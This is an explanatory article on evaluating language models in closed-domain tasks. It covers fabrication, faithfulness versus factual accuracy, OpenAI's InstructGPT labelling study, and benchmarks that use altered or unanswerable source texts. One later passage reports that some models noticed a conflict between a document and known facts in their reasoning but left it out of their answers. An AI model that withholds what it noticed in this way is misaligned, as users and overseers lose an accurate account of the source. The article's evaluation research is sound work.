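# Closed-domain tasks in language model evaluation: judging fabrication, explicit constraints and appropriateness

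## What a closed-domain task is and what is judged in it

In a closed-domain task, a language model receives a source text and has to respond from that text alone. For example, a person might paste in a report and ask for a summary, or paste in a contract and ask when it expires. An open-domain task has no source text. If a person asks who won a Nobel Prize in some year, the model answers from what it learned in training. Researchers who evaluate language models use closed-domain tasks mainly to find out how often a model makes things up. They can also judge whether the response follows the instructions in the request and whether it suits its readers and setting.

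OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations, but not the tasks themselves. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model is told to use only the information in a given context but "makes up extra information that was not in that context". OpenAI's example is a summary that includes information missing from the article. An open-domain hallucination occurs when a model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any particular input. The closed-domain definition depends on where the information came from, so even a true statement can be a closed-domain hallucination. A narrower term for this error is "fabrication", which here means a claim that the source text does not support. A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own.

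A year earlier, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had defined the closed-domain task itself as one whose output should not contain information absent from the input. The two definitions differ slightly, in that OpenAI's 2023 wording requires an instruction to stick to the text, while the 2022 wording lets an evaluator infer the restriction from the kind of task.

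The usual closed-domain tasks are summarisation, question answering from a passage, extraction (pulling out names, dates or other listed items) and rewriting. In a sample of requests from OpenAI's customers, contractors classed 6.6 percent as rewriting, 4.2 percent as summarisation, 2.6 percent as question answering from a passage and 1.9 percent as extraction, or about 15 percent in all. These figures describe only the users of an early product. Rewriting fits the category least well, because it is closed-domain only when the request is for the same content in different words. One of the example rewriting requests in the same work supplies the summary of a Broadway play and asks for the outline of a commercial, which nobody could write without adding something.

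### A library notice and five claims

Suppose a public library has this notice for its members:

> The Elm Street library will close on 3 March for roof repairs. It is expected to reopen in early April. Loans due during the closure are extended to 15 April.

The request to the model is to summarise the notice for members in at most two sentences, using only the notice, and to state the new due date. Response A reads:

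> Elm Street library closes on 3 March for roof repairs after last winter's storm and reopens on 1 April. Loans due during the closure are extended to 15 April.

It looks fine at a glance. To judge it properly, an evaluator splits it into claims and looks for each one in the notice.

| Claim in response A | What the notice contains | Does the notice support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The library closes on 3 March | The same date | Yes |
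| The closure is for roof repairs | The same reason | Yes |
| The repairs follow a storm last winter | Nothing about a storm | No |
| The library reopens on 1 April | An expected reopening in early April | No |
| Loans due during the closure are extended to 15 April | The same extension | Yes |

The storm has no basis in the source. The reopening date is a subtler case because 1 April is in early April, so it doesn't contradict the source. But the response has turned a rough period into a particular day and an expectation into a fact, and a member who arrives on 1 April may find the doors locked. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) warns evaluators who split a response into claims to keep "X is true" separate from "X is likely true". Other cases are less clear, and evaluations need written rules for them. If a response described the closure as lasting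 about a month, for example, one evaluator might accept the inference and another reject it.

### Faithful and factual

A response is faithful if it contains no fabrication, and factual if it is true of the world. It can be one without being the other. If a storm did damage the roof in January, the storm claim is factual but still a fabrication, so nothing in the table depends on whether there was a storm. If the librarian mistyped the notice and the doors actually close on 4 March, a summary that gives the date as "3 March" is faithful but not factual.

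*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy in a study of one-sentence news summaries. In one example, an article about candidates for mayor of London never mentions the year of the election, but a model's summary included "2016". The year was correct, but the article did not support it. For 500 BBC articles, trained annotators marked every unsupported span in summaries from four systems and in the journalists' own. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained some unsupported content, and over 90 percent of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Those systems were far weaker than current models, so the rates don't describe models today, but the distinction is still used.

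Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count against a model. Maynez and colleagues, who reported this lack of consensus, favoured allowing true additions because a good sports report, for instance, draws on knowledge of the game to add colour. That seems right for a sports report, but it is much less persuasive when the request restricts the model to the source text, as the library's does. Excusing true additions is also less practical, because the evaluator has to do research outside the source text to find out which ones are true.

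The two properties can also conflict. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in the hallucination benchmark *HalluLens*, give the example of a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the games took place according to the document has stated a true fact but failed the task. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found a real case in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave nine models short structured facts, some deliberately falsified, to put into sentences, with instructions to use only the input and preserve every value. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Such cases were rare enough that falsified inputs lowered the average faithfulness score by only about 0.05 on a five-point scale.

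The difference can be put exactly. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two labels for a response, and their definitions carry over to a source text S, where S ⊨ c means that S gives sufficient evidence for claim c:

- Under the faithfulness criterion, a response fails if it contains any claim c for which S ⊨ c does not hold.
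- Under the factual-correctness criterion, a response fails if it contains any claim that S contradicts, or any specific claim that is untrue.

Response A fails on faithfulness whether or not there was a storm. It fails on factual correctness only if there was no storm or the library reopens on a different day. Confusing the two criteria has measurable effects. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then had language models label the same answers. Replacing a faithfulness-style prompt with one about factual correctness improved agreement with the human labels for most pairings of a labelling model with an answering model. In closed-domain evaluation, a labeller can make the opposite mistake by accepting an unsupported addition because they recognise it as true.

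### Contradicted and merely unsupported

"Loans are extended to 20 April" contradicts the notice, whereas "After last winter's storm" is only unsupported, because the notice contains no information on the matter. Valjakka and colleagues point out that lack of support is the weaker condition, since a source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it.

Many papers call these errors intrinsic and extrinsic, but they define the terms differently. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source and extrinsic errors as those that add unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the source, whether or not it contradicts anything. Bang and colleagues extend "intrinsic" to content that the input does not support, and define "extrinsic" by inconsistency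 with the training data. The storm is therefore extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition but intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definition.

The choice of definition affects whether response A counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues label each claim true, false or unknown, and say that a response hallucinates only if at least one claim is false. The claim about the storm would be unknown, so response A would not count, unless the evaluator also stipulates that the notice is a complete account of events, as Liu and colleagues do for a news article in one of their examples. OpenAI's definition counts the storm without that stipulation because it is extra information. That is the better rule for a request like the library's. It is still worth recording which kind of fabrication occurred, since a wrong due date may cost a member a fine, while believing in the storm would not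 cost them any money.

### Three judgements on one response

Response A contains two fabrications but otherwise does well. It satisfies the explicit constraints (the requirements stated in the request) on length and content, since it stays within the two-sentence limit and gives the new due date. It is also appropriate, meaning acceptable in the role and setting in which the library uses the model, because its tone is plain and polite and the library could send it to members without embarrassment.

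A summary can also be faithful to the notice and still fail another judgement. One that spread the notice's facts over three sentences would break the length limit. One that kept to the facts and the limit but ended with "so even you lot have no excuse" would fail only on appropriateness. A single overall grade would hide these differences. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 evaluation recorded the three judgements separately.

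The criteria overlap, however. "Using only the notice" is itself an explicit constraint, so the two claims that make response A fail on fabrication also, strictly, make it fail on constraints. Entering the failure in both columns counts one fault twice. It is cleaner to record it as fabrication and keep the constraints column for everything else in the request.

The instruction can also greatly change a model's behaviour. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, gave models reference material that answered only some parts of a question. Without instructions on how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 140 of the 196 parts that the material did not cover, or 71 percent. Adding one sentence that told the model to stay within the material cut that to zero. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the same sentence cut the rate from 90 percent to 6, though the model then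 withheld an answer on 7 percent of the parts that the material did cover. The difference between OpenAI's definition and Ouyang and colleagues' therefore matters, because stating the restriction changes what a test measures, from the model's default behaviour to its ability to comply, and the results may be very different.

### Why evaluators choose these tasks

Closed-domain tasks are attractive because all the evidence is on the page. Anyone who can read the library's notice can check every claim in response A in a minute or so, with no expertise in roofs or libraries. Open-domain claims are harder to check. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, quotes Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues' explanation that this takes searches and information gathering outside the session. Bang and colleagues add that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what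 is true, which can be hard to define and even controversial.

OpenAI evaluated the two kinds of hallucination differently. For closed-domain hallucinations, it used human evaluation and GPT-4 prompted to act as a classifier. For open-domain ones, it had to collect real responses that had been flagged as untrue, review them, and build a factual reference set "where it was possible to do so". On these internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. These differences are hard to interpret because they do not show how much fabrication remained, the two tests differed in difficulty, and GPT-4 was also one of the graders.

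There is a theoretical reason to expect faster progress on closed-domain tasks. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on certain open-domain falsehoods. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much probability belongs to facts that never appeared at all. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, gives unseen statements of this sort about that much probability. Since false candidates vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of it lands on falsehoods. Leaving out small correction terms,

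rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − degree of miscalibration.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate the limit with birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They expect that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least 20 percent of all birthday facts wrong.

This argument does not apply to closed-domain tasks. Kalai and Vempala remark that there is "no clear statistical argument" that closed-domain hallucinations must occur, because if a developer can detect a fabrication from the source text and the response alone, they can filter out that response. They note that OpenAI's larger improvement on closed-domain tasks is consistent with this reasoning.

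The remark depends on its "if", because a filter can remove only the fabrications it recognises. Kalai and colleagues later extended the theory to models responding to prompts. They found that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, misjudges whether a response is valid. Including the evidence in the prompt lowers that minimum only as far as the model can use the evidence. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the whole word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, correctly counted one.

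Developers have not eliminated fabrication. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on questions about supplied documents, including questions whose answers the documents did not contain. Two models each found about 90 percent of the facts that were present, but one fabricated absent facts 3.37 percent of the time, while the other's rate was 46 percentage points higher. Fabrication increased with longer inputs. GLM 4.6, which had a relatively low fabrication rate on shorter inputs, fabricated answers to 69.53 percent of the unanswerable questions when the input was 200,000 tokens (word fragments) long.

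## The InstructGPT evaluation: three yes-or-no labels on each response

In early 2022, OpenAI published an evaluation with separate labels for fabrication, explicit constraints and appropriateness. It tested InstructGPT, a family of models OpenAI made by training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so someone who pasted in an article and asked for a summary might get another paragraph of the article instead.

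Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with two versions of it that had been trained further, at three model sizes from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the supervised model, contractors wrote good responses to many requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For InstructGPT, contractors also ranked several responses to the same request from best to worst. A separate reward model learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. These models are long obsolete, but the evaluation is still a useful example because OpenAI published so much detail about it, including the labelling form.

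### The requests and the labellers

Customers had typed the 3,196 test requests into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The team divided its data by customer, so that no customer's requests appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a model might have trained on one version of a customer's request and been tested on a near-copy. The test set averaged 1.81 requests per customer, so it covered roughly 1,770 customers.

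Real requests show what people want from a model, but few of them are closed-domain, which is a problem for closed-domain evaluation. The usual closed-domain tasks, excluding rewriting, made up only 8.7 percent of the requests used for the reward model. When contractors labelled test requests directly, they marked 11.8 percent as closed-domain, or about 377 requests if they labelled the whole test set. The source texts were probably short, too. Across OpenAI's wider data, the median summarisation request was 284 tokens, or roughly 200 words, including the text to summarise.

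The categories were also a little loose. One example request for "closed" question answering is "What shape is the earth?" with four options. It includes no source text, so a labeller could only check the answer against their own knowledge.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them with a screening process in four parts:

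- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers.
- They ranked several responses by overall quality, again for comparison with the researchers.
- They wrote responses to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

To pass, candidates needed about 75 percent agreement on the first two parts and a grade of about 6 on the third. No part directly tested whether a candidate could find an unsupported claim in a summary. That is understandable in a study mainly about preferences and harm, but it leaves open how good the labelers were at the judgments used to calculate the fabrication rate.

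### The labelling form

A labeller saw the request and one response, and first rated the response's overall quality from 1 to 7. Then came a set of yes-or-no labels. After going through each response in this way, the labeller ranked all the responses to that request, with ties allowed. Four of the eleven yes-or-no labels matter here. Applied to response A, the summary of the library notice with the invented storm and the over-precise reopening date, they would come out like this:

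| Label on OpenAI's list | Desired answer | Answer for response A |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | No | Yes |
| Satisfies constraint provided in the instruction | Yes | Yes |
| Inappropriate for customer assistant | No | No |
| Fails to follow the correct instruction / task | No | No |

The other seven labels covered sexual content, violent content, encouragement of violence or self-harm, denigration of a protected class, harmful advice, opinions, and moral judgements.

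Labels like these are quick to apply and easy to count, but they leave out a lot of detail. The hallucination label doesn't record how many fabrications a response contains or how serious they are. Response A contains two and gets a single "yes", the same label it would get for ten. The constraint label has a similar problem when a response satisfies only some of a request's constraints.

The published screenshot of the form shows a request to summarize a news article, yet the form has no field for hallucination or for constraints. Ouyang and colleagues mention that they changed the fields during the project, so the screenshot probably comes from a different stage. Fewer responses than the full test set may therefore have a fabrication label.

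### What OpenAI told the labellers

OpenAI asked labellers to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Truthfulness included a rule against fabrication. In tasks like summarisation, a response should use only information from the input, "not making up details that are not part of the input description".

A second rule, under helpfulness, covered invented context. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the response shouldn't say that the user is busy this time but free next weekend. But if the user asks for an email to Socrates, the model can make up any context, because the task implies it. This sensible distinction handles many of the rewriting and drafting requests that fit the closed-domain category badly.

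The second rule, however, has an exception for "things like facts about the world". A labeller who remembered last winter's storm could reasonably have wondered whether the exception applied to response A. The summarisation rule suggests that it doesn't, but the published excerpt of the instructions doesn't explain how the two rules interact. Labellers could ask about such cases in a shared chat room, so part of the definition of fabrication they used may have existed only there.

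OpenAI also told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. Even then, they could favour a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. These priorities governed the ratings and rankings, but should not have affected the hallucination label, which depends only on whether a response's claims are in the source text. The training priorities did affect what InstructGPT learned, because its reward model predicted the choices of labellers who had put helpfulness first.

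### Why "potentially harmful" became "inappropriate for a customer assistant"

Early in the project, labellers also judged whether each response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much guessing about how the response would be used. A toxic paragraph is harmful if a chatbot sends it to a customer, but it might be useful to someone training a filter for toxic text. The labellers couldn't tell how a response would be used, particularly because the requests came from people experimenting in the Playground and not from finished products.

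The replacement labels were narrower. Labellers can see whether a response contains violent content. To judge whether it would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, they have to imagine a setting, but everyone imagines roughly the same one. They no longer need to speculate about the user's plans.

The drawback is that the imagined setting may be wrong. One of the illustrative requests sets up "Marv", a chatbot that reluctantly gives sarcastic answers. The user asked for sarcasm, but a labeller who applied the customer-assistant standard literally would have to mark down a sarcastic reply. Later evaluations have tied appropriateness more closely to the model's actual role.

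### The results

InstructGPT fabricated information in 21 percent of its responses to closed-domain requests, against 41 percent for GPT-3. This is the figure that Ouyang and colleagues put in their introduction. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that announced the models, also covers the supervised model. The values in OpenAI's chart are:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
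|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a fabrication | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Responses appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

InstructGPT's fabrication rate is 17.2 percent in the blog post and 21 percent in the paper, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either. GPT-3's rate is the same in both, which suggests that the discrepancy comes from which InstructGPT responses the team counted. The final model had two variants, one trained with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed into the reinforcement learning and one trained without it. The paper normally uses the name InstructGPT only for the first. Perhaps the blog post used the second, or an average of the two.

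There is some evidence against this. The blog post's toxicity score for InstructGPT matches the paper's score for the 175-billion-parameter model with the mixture. The match also casts doubt on the chart's caption, which says the results combine all model sizes. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but by either figure InstructGPT fabricated at most about half as often as GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues published the results for constraints only as a chart, without exact values. InstructGPT satisfied explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. The chart's scale is marked only up to 50 percent, so even the best models probably satisfied them only about half the time. The team noticed that performance fell when a request combined several constraints, such as asking for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The models also had difficulty writing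 a summary in a set number of sentences, so the library's two-sentence limit would have been hard for them in 2022.

The constraint figure is also hard to interpret because a yes-or-no label has no option for "not applicable", and only about a quarter of the requests in the reward model's training data contained an ordinary explicit constraint. If some labellers answered "no" when there was no constraint to satisfy, the published share is too low for every model.

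InstructGPT was also less likely than GPT-3 to attempt the wrong task. The remaining labels, such as violent content, applied to too few responses to show a significant difference.

### Why the supervised model fabricated least

Surprisingly, the supervised model fabricated least of the three, at 7.8 percent. Training on human responses appears to have removed about four-fifths of GPT-3's fabrication. InstructGPT fabricated more than twice as often as the supervised model, even though its training was more elaborate. The text of OpenAI's blog post compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 but does not comment on the supervised model's lower rate.

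Length is probably part of the explanation. The label applies to the whole response, so a longer response has more chances to fail. Suppose that a response contains n claims and that each has the same independent probability p of being a fabrication. Then

probability that the response fails = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of being fabricated, a response with two claims fails about 10 percent of the time and a response with eight claims about 34 percent. A model that makes more claims per response could therefore look more than three times worse than another model with the same fabrication rate per claim.

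Contractors wrote most of the requests in the supervised model's training data, and their example responses to those requests had a median length of just 18 tokens, which probably explains the model's brevity. In a separate toxicity test, labellers rated the supervised model least toxic but also liked it least, so Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was producing "very short or degenerate responses".

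One published example shows how brevity can help a response avoid fabrication. The request was to make a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The contractor wrote a bare list of nine ingredients, all in the recipe. InstructGPT's list was much more detailed and included 8 zucchini, 1 pound of ground beef and a quarter of a cup of ketchup. The recipe contains none of these quantities, so they are fabrications, even though a shopper might well prefer the more detailed list.

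Labellers' preferences may have contributed to the fabrication. Labellers who put helpfulness first could have favoured full, specific answers, and training against the reward model would then have pushed InstructGPT towards such answers. In direct comparisons between the largest models, labellers preferred InstructGPT's response to the supervised model's about 73 percent of the time. This shows that a preference score can rise while the fabrication rate gets worse, a problem that recurs in later training methods. The comparisons covered all kinds of request, most of them open-ended, so they don't show that labellers preferred the fabrications.

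Two other differences make it difficult to blame reinforcement learning alone. Closed-domain requests made up 27 percent of the supervised model's training data but only 19 percent of the reward model's. The supervised model was also trained to imitate the contractors' responses for 16 passes through the data, while InstructGPT started reinforcement learning from a version trained for only two. Comparing response lengths or counting fabrications per claim would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI published neither for the closed-domain requests.

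### How much the numbers can support

The gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is at least 20 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance, though its meaning is less certain. Even if each of the roughly 377 closed-domain requests counted only once, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 5 points for GPT-3 and 4 for InstructGPT.

Some of GPT-3's fabrications were failures to understand the task. In one published example, GPT-3 was given a news passage and asked for two bullet points about employment trends. It continued the article instead, adding new statistics and a quotation from an economist. A labeller would rightly mark this as fabrication, but it is a different fault from misreporting the passage in a summary. The drop in the fabrication rate from 41 percent to 21 percent therefore combines improvements in recognising what the user wants and in sticking to the source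 text. Counting fabrications only among responses that attempted the right task would have separated the two. The requests also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier models of the same type.

InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on one of the automatic tests in the same study, SQuAD 2.0, which is a set of questions about short passages. OpenAI told the models to answer "Not in background" if the passage did not contain enough information, and scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100, the supervised model 57.7 and InstructGPT 59.9. This scoring method penalises correct answers written as full sentences, so the results don't prove that InstructGPT read the passages less well. But they are a reason not to assume from its lower fabrication rate that InstructGPT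 is better at closed-domain tasks in general.

The 21 percent in the paper's introduction is also an average over small, medium and large models, so it can't be assigned to any one model that a customer could have used. The paper charts the labels by model size but doesn't print the values.

The labellers were also not the users, so they had to infer what each user wanted from the text of the request. They marked the intention behind 7.9 percent of the test requests as unclear. In another illustrative request, a parent asks for a summary suitable for a second-grade student. If the response explains a difficult word or adds a familiar comparison, a strict labeller marks a fabrication, even though the parent may be pleased with the addition.

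The biggest gap in the evidence about the labels is that the study has no agreement figures for fabrication, constraints or appropriateness. Ouyang and colleagues report only how often labellers agreed on which response they preferred. Labellers agreed 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Both figures include agreement by chance. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so most of the data has no second label to check against the first.

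Without such figures, nobody can tell how many fabrications the labellers missed. If they missed the same proportion for every model, the true rates would be higher than reported, but the order of the models would stay the same. However, the proportion may well have differed. An invented pound of ground beef in a sensible-looking shopping list is harder to spot than a paragraph of invented news, so the labellers may have overlooked more of InstructGPT's fabrications than GPT-3's.

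## Choosing source texts and writing requests that reveal fabrication

OpenAI's 2022 evaluation used requests its customers had submitted, and only about one in eight was closed-domain. Evaluators who write their own requests can focus on cases where models tend to invent things. They have to choose a task, a source text and a wording, and account for the fact that a model may be able to answer without the source text.

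### The task and the text

Questions are better than summaries for testing a particular point. A model writing a summary can skip a gap in the source text without anyone noticing, but an evaluator can write a question about the gap itself. An extraction request can also target a gap by listing a field that the text lacks, such as a phone number. Summary requests can call for missing information too. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for a summary of reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca when the text may not contain any.

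The source text should be easy enough that a wrong answer suggests fabrication rather than poor reading. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer at the right times, built one of its two sets from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly. It then altered the questions or passages so that a model should sometimes decline. If a model fails an altered version, the difficulty of the original is unlikely to be the reason.

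Fabrication increases with the length of the input, so a test for a product that handles long documents needs long documents. Extra material can lower accuracy even when the right passage is present. When *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) added four documents on similar subjects to the one correct document supplied with each question, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 93.9 to 84.3 percent, and GPT-4o's from 94.1 to 92.2 percent.

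### The wording that closes the domain

If the request is just "Summarise this notice", the invented storm still counts as a fabrication, but it would be harsh to mark down a short explanation of an unfamiliar word. If the request is "Summarise this notice using only the information in it", the explanation counts as a fabrication too. If a member pastes in the notice and asks "What should I do with my books?", the task is not closed-domain, so the judge can object to claims that are false or contradict the notice, but not to sensible advice from elsewhere.

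Small changes in a request's wording can greatly affect how often a model follows the source text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a sentence that contradicted a fact such as who directed a film. When the request began "Based ONLY on document", the models followed the sentence nearly every time. When it began "Use your own knowledge", they followed it between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model.

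Less obvious differences between prompts also affect how often a model fabricates. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) used three prompt templates for the same kind of question. The small model LLaMA-2-7B fabricated between 32 and 40 percent of its sentences with one template and about 16 percent with another. An evaluator should therefore use the same wording for every model and publish it with the results.

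### When the model already knows the answer

A model can answer correctly without using the source text. Wu and colleagues drew their questions from real web pages, and GPT-4o answered 46.7 percent of the questions correctly with no document. The simplest precaution is to ask every question once without the source text, as they did.

This also allows a rough correction. Let a be the model's accuracy with the text and m its accuracy from memory. Suppose that it successfully uses the text on a share u of the questions and falls back on memory for the rest. Then

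a = u + (1 − u)m, so u = (a − m) / (1 − m).

The first two columns below are Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, and the last applies the formula.

| Subject | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | Estimated use of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 8.8% | 97.1% | 97% |
| Years from Wikipedia | 54.0% | 99.0% | 98% |
| Olympic records | 62.8% | 92.1% | 79% |
| Drug dosages | 57.8% | 86.3% | 68% |

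The estimate assumes that whether the model can answer a question without the text doesn't depend on whether it finds the answer there. That may not be true, but the estimate still suggests that 86 percent on drug dosages is less impressive than it looks. News was the best subject for this purpose because the model could answer so few news questions without the text.

### Texts altered to contradict common knowledge

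A stronger remedy is to change the text so that its answer differs from the one the model knows. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions. For each question, a language model wrote a long passage with made-up evidence for a wrong answer. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and its passage states that wood is magnetic. The instructions told the models being tested to use only the passage, so the passage's answer counted as correct.

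GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the original questions correctly with no passage. With the altered passages, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5 percent of the time. People scored 95 percent on a sample, so the passages were clear enough. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its score shouldn't be read as current, but it shows that a model can do very well on ordinary questions and still depart from the text about half the time.

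How the evaluator alters the text makes a big difference. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly, significantly or comically. Across the whole set, models followed an alteration less often the further it was from the truth. In one case, the document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, as 30 mg, while GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20. The model answered 45 when they changed the document to 45 mg, but went back to 20 when they changed it to 300 mg.

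An evaluator who wants to test ordinary reading should also keep the source text coherent, by making plausible changes and carrying them through the whole text. A crude name swap leaves behind details that fit only the original name. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies that seemed to contradict each other. When one study swapped names in existing passages, models kept to their remembered answer about 47 percent of the time. When the other used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, models followed the text about 96 percent of the time.

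### Do these tests reward falsehood?

A model can score well on Ming and colleagues' altered passages by repeating false statements, which seems a strange thing to encourage. Wu and colleagues count the same behaviour as an error. When the document was wrong and GPT-4o could answer correctly without it, GPT-4o still followed the document 60.8 percent of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3 percent of the time.

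The usual reply is that the test measures whether the model follows the source, not what it knows. This is convincing when the request is about the source. If a historian asks what a seventeenth-century pamphlet gives as the cause of plague, they want the pamphlet's explanation. Models do fail to report sources faithfully. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet reported official-looking documents as written only 66.7 percent of the time when the documents contradicted what it took to be true, about 32 percentage points less often than when they agreed with it. When the model reasoned step by step first, it reported the contradicting documents as written only 10.3 percent of the time, and often treated them as parodies or thought experiments.

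The reply is weaker when the request leaves the domain open. Wu and colleagues' standard prompt told models to use the retrieved text but didn't forbid other knowledge, so it was reasonable to expect them to reject a dose ten times too high. The two scoring rules are compatible because they apply to different requests. A test that combines the closed request with the open scoring rule is harder to defend. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to answer using only the supplied passages, planted a wrong name, date or number in one passage, and counted any answer as a failure. Even when explicitly told to decline if the passages were insufficient, the models answered 41.6 percent of these questions. This is useful evidence that they don't notice bad sources, but a model that repeated the planted answer had followed the prompt.

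A response can also serve both purposes by giving the document's answer and pointing out that it looks wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, object that most tests record only which answer a model chose, not whether it told the user about the conflict. They gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models reliably got right, and only about a third of the responses mentioned the problem. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answers.

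Luo and colleagues also found that models followed the *FaithEval* passages less often than the other misleading documents, perhaps because a claim such as wood being magnetic is easy to disbelieve. A poor score on such passages may therefore overstate how often a model would depart from a document with an ordinary mistake.

A model that warns that the document is wrong is, strictly speaking, adding outside information. Counting this as fabrication would be unreasonable, so the labelling rules should exempt comments that the model clearly separates from its report of the text.

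### Facts newer than the training data

Another way to rule out memory is to use facts that did not exist when the model was trained. Ridder and Schilling collected sentences from Wikipedia articles created after 22 February 2024 and checked that every dated reference was also from after that date. GPT-4o turned each sentence into a question. The tested model then received each question twice, once with the passage containing the answer and once with unrelated passages.

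About 21 percent of LLaMA-2-7B's sentences were fabricated, as were about 10 percent of those from Mistral-7B, another small model. GPT-4o labelled the sentences and agreed with people on 97.8 percent of a sample of 274. Recent facts are useful because evaluators don't have to guess what a model learned from training data that its developer may never have published.

The method has two weaknesses. The questions go out of date as soon as somebody trains a newer model, and unrelated passages make it fairly obvious that the answer is missing. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) address both in *DeclineCraft*. They wrote 300 questions about features that the documentation of the video game Minecraft covered only after 31 March 2025, and supplied older pages on closely related features. When the test goes out of date, they can regenerate it with a later date. They also asked every model the questions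 without any documents, to check whether its training data included the newer pages.

On average, the models responded that they lacked the answer on 56.4 percent of these questions. The test covered 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning. Neither larger nor newer models did reliably better. The test isn't purely closed-domain, because it allowed models to use their own knowledge, but they should have had none on these points.

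### Questions the text cannot answer

If the answer isn't in the text, any confident answer is a fabrication, whatever the model learned in training. The best-known early test of this kind is SQuAD 2.0, the set of passage questions on which InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid people to write more than 50,000 unanswerable questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, which had to contain something that looked like an answer. One question is about the name of a 1937 treaty that its paragraph mentions but doesn't name. The paragraph does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a model could mistake for the answer.

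A leading system of the time scored 66 out of 100 on the version with these traps, compared with 86 on the earlier version, in which every question had an answer. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting phrase the writer had in mind. Unanswerable questions generated by a program were much easier, with top scores at least 15 points higher. SQuAD 2.0 is now part of AbstentionBench, a larger collection that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used to test its models.

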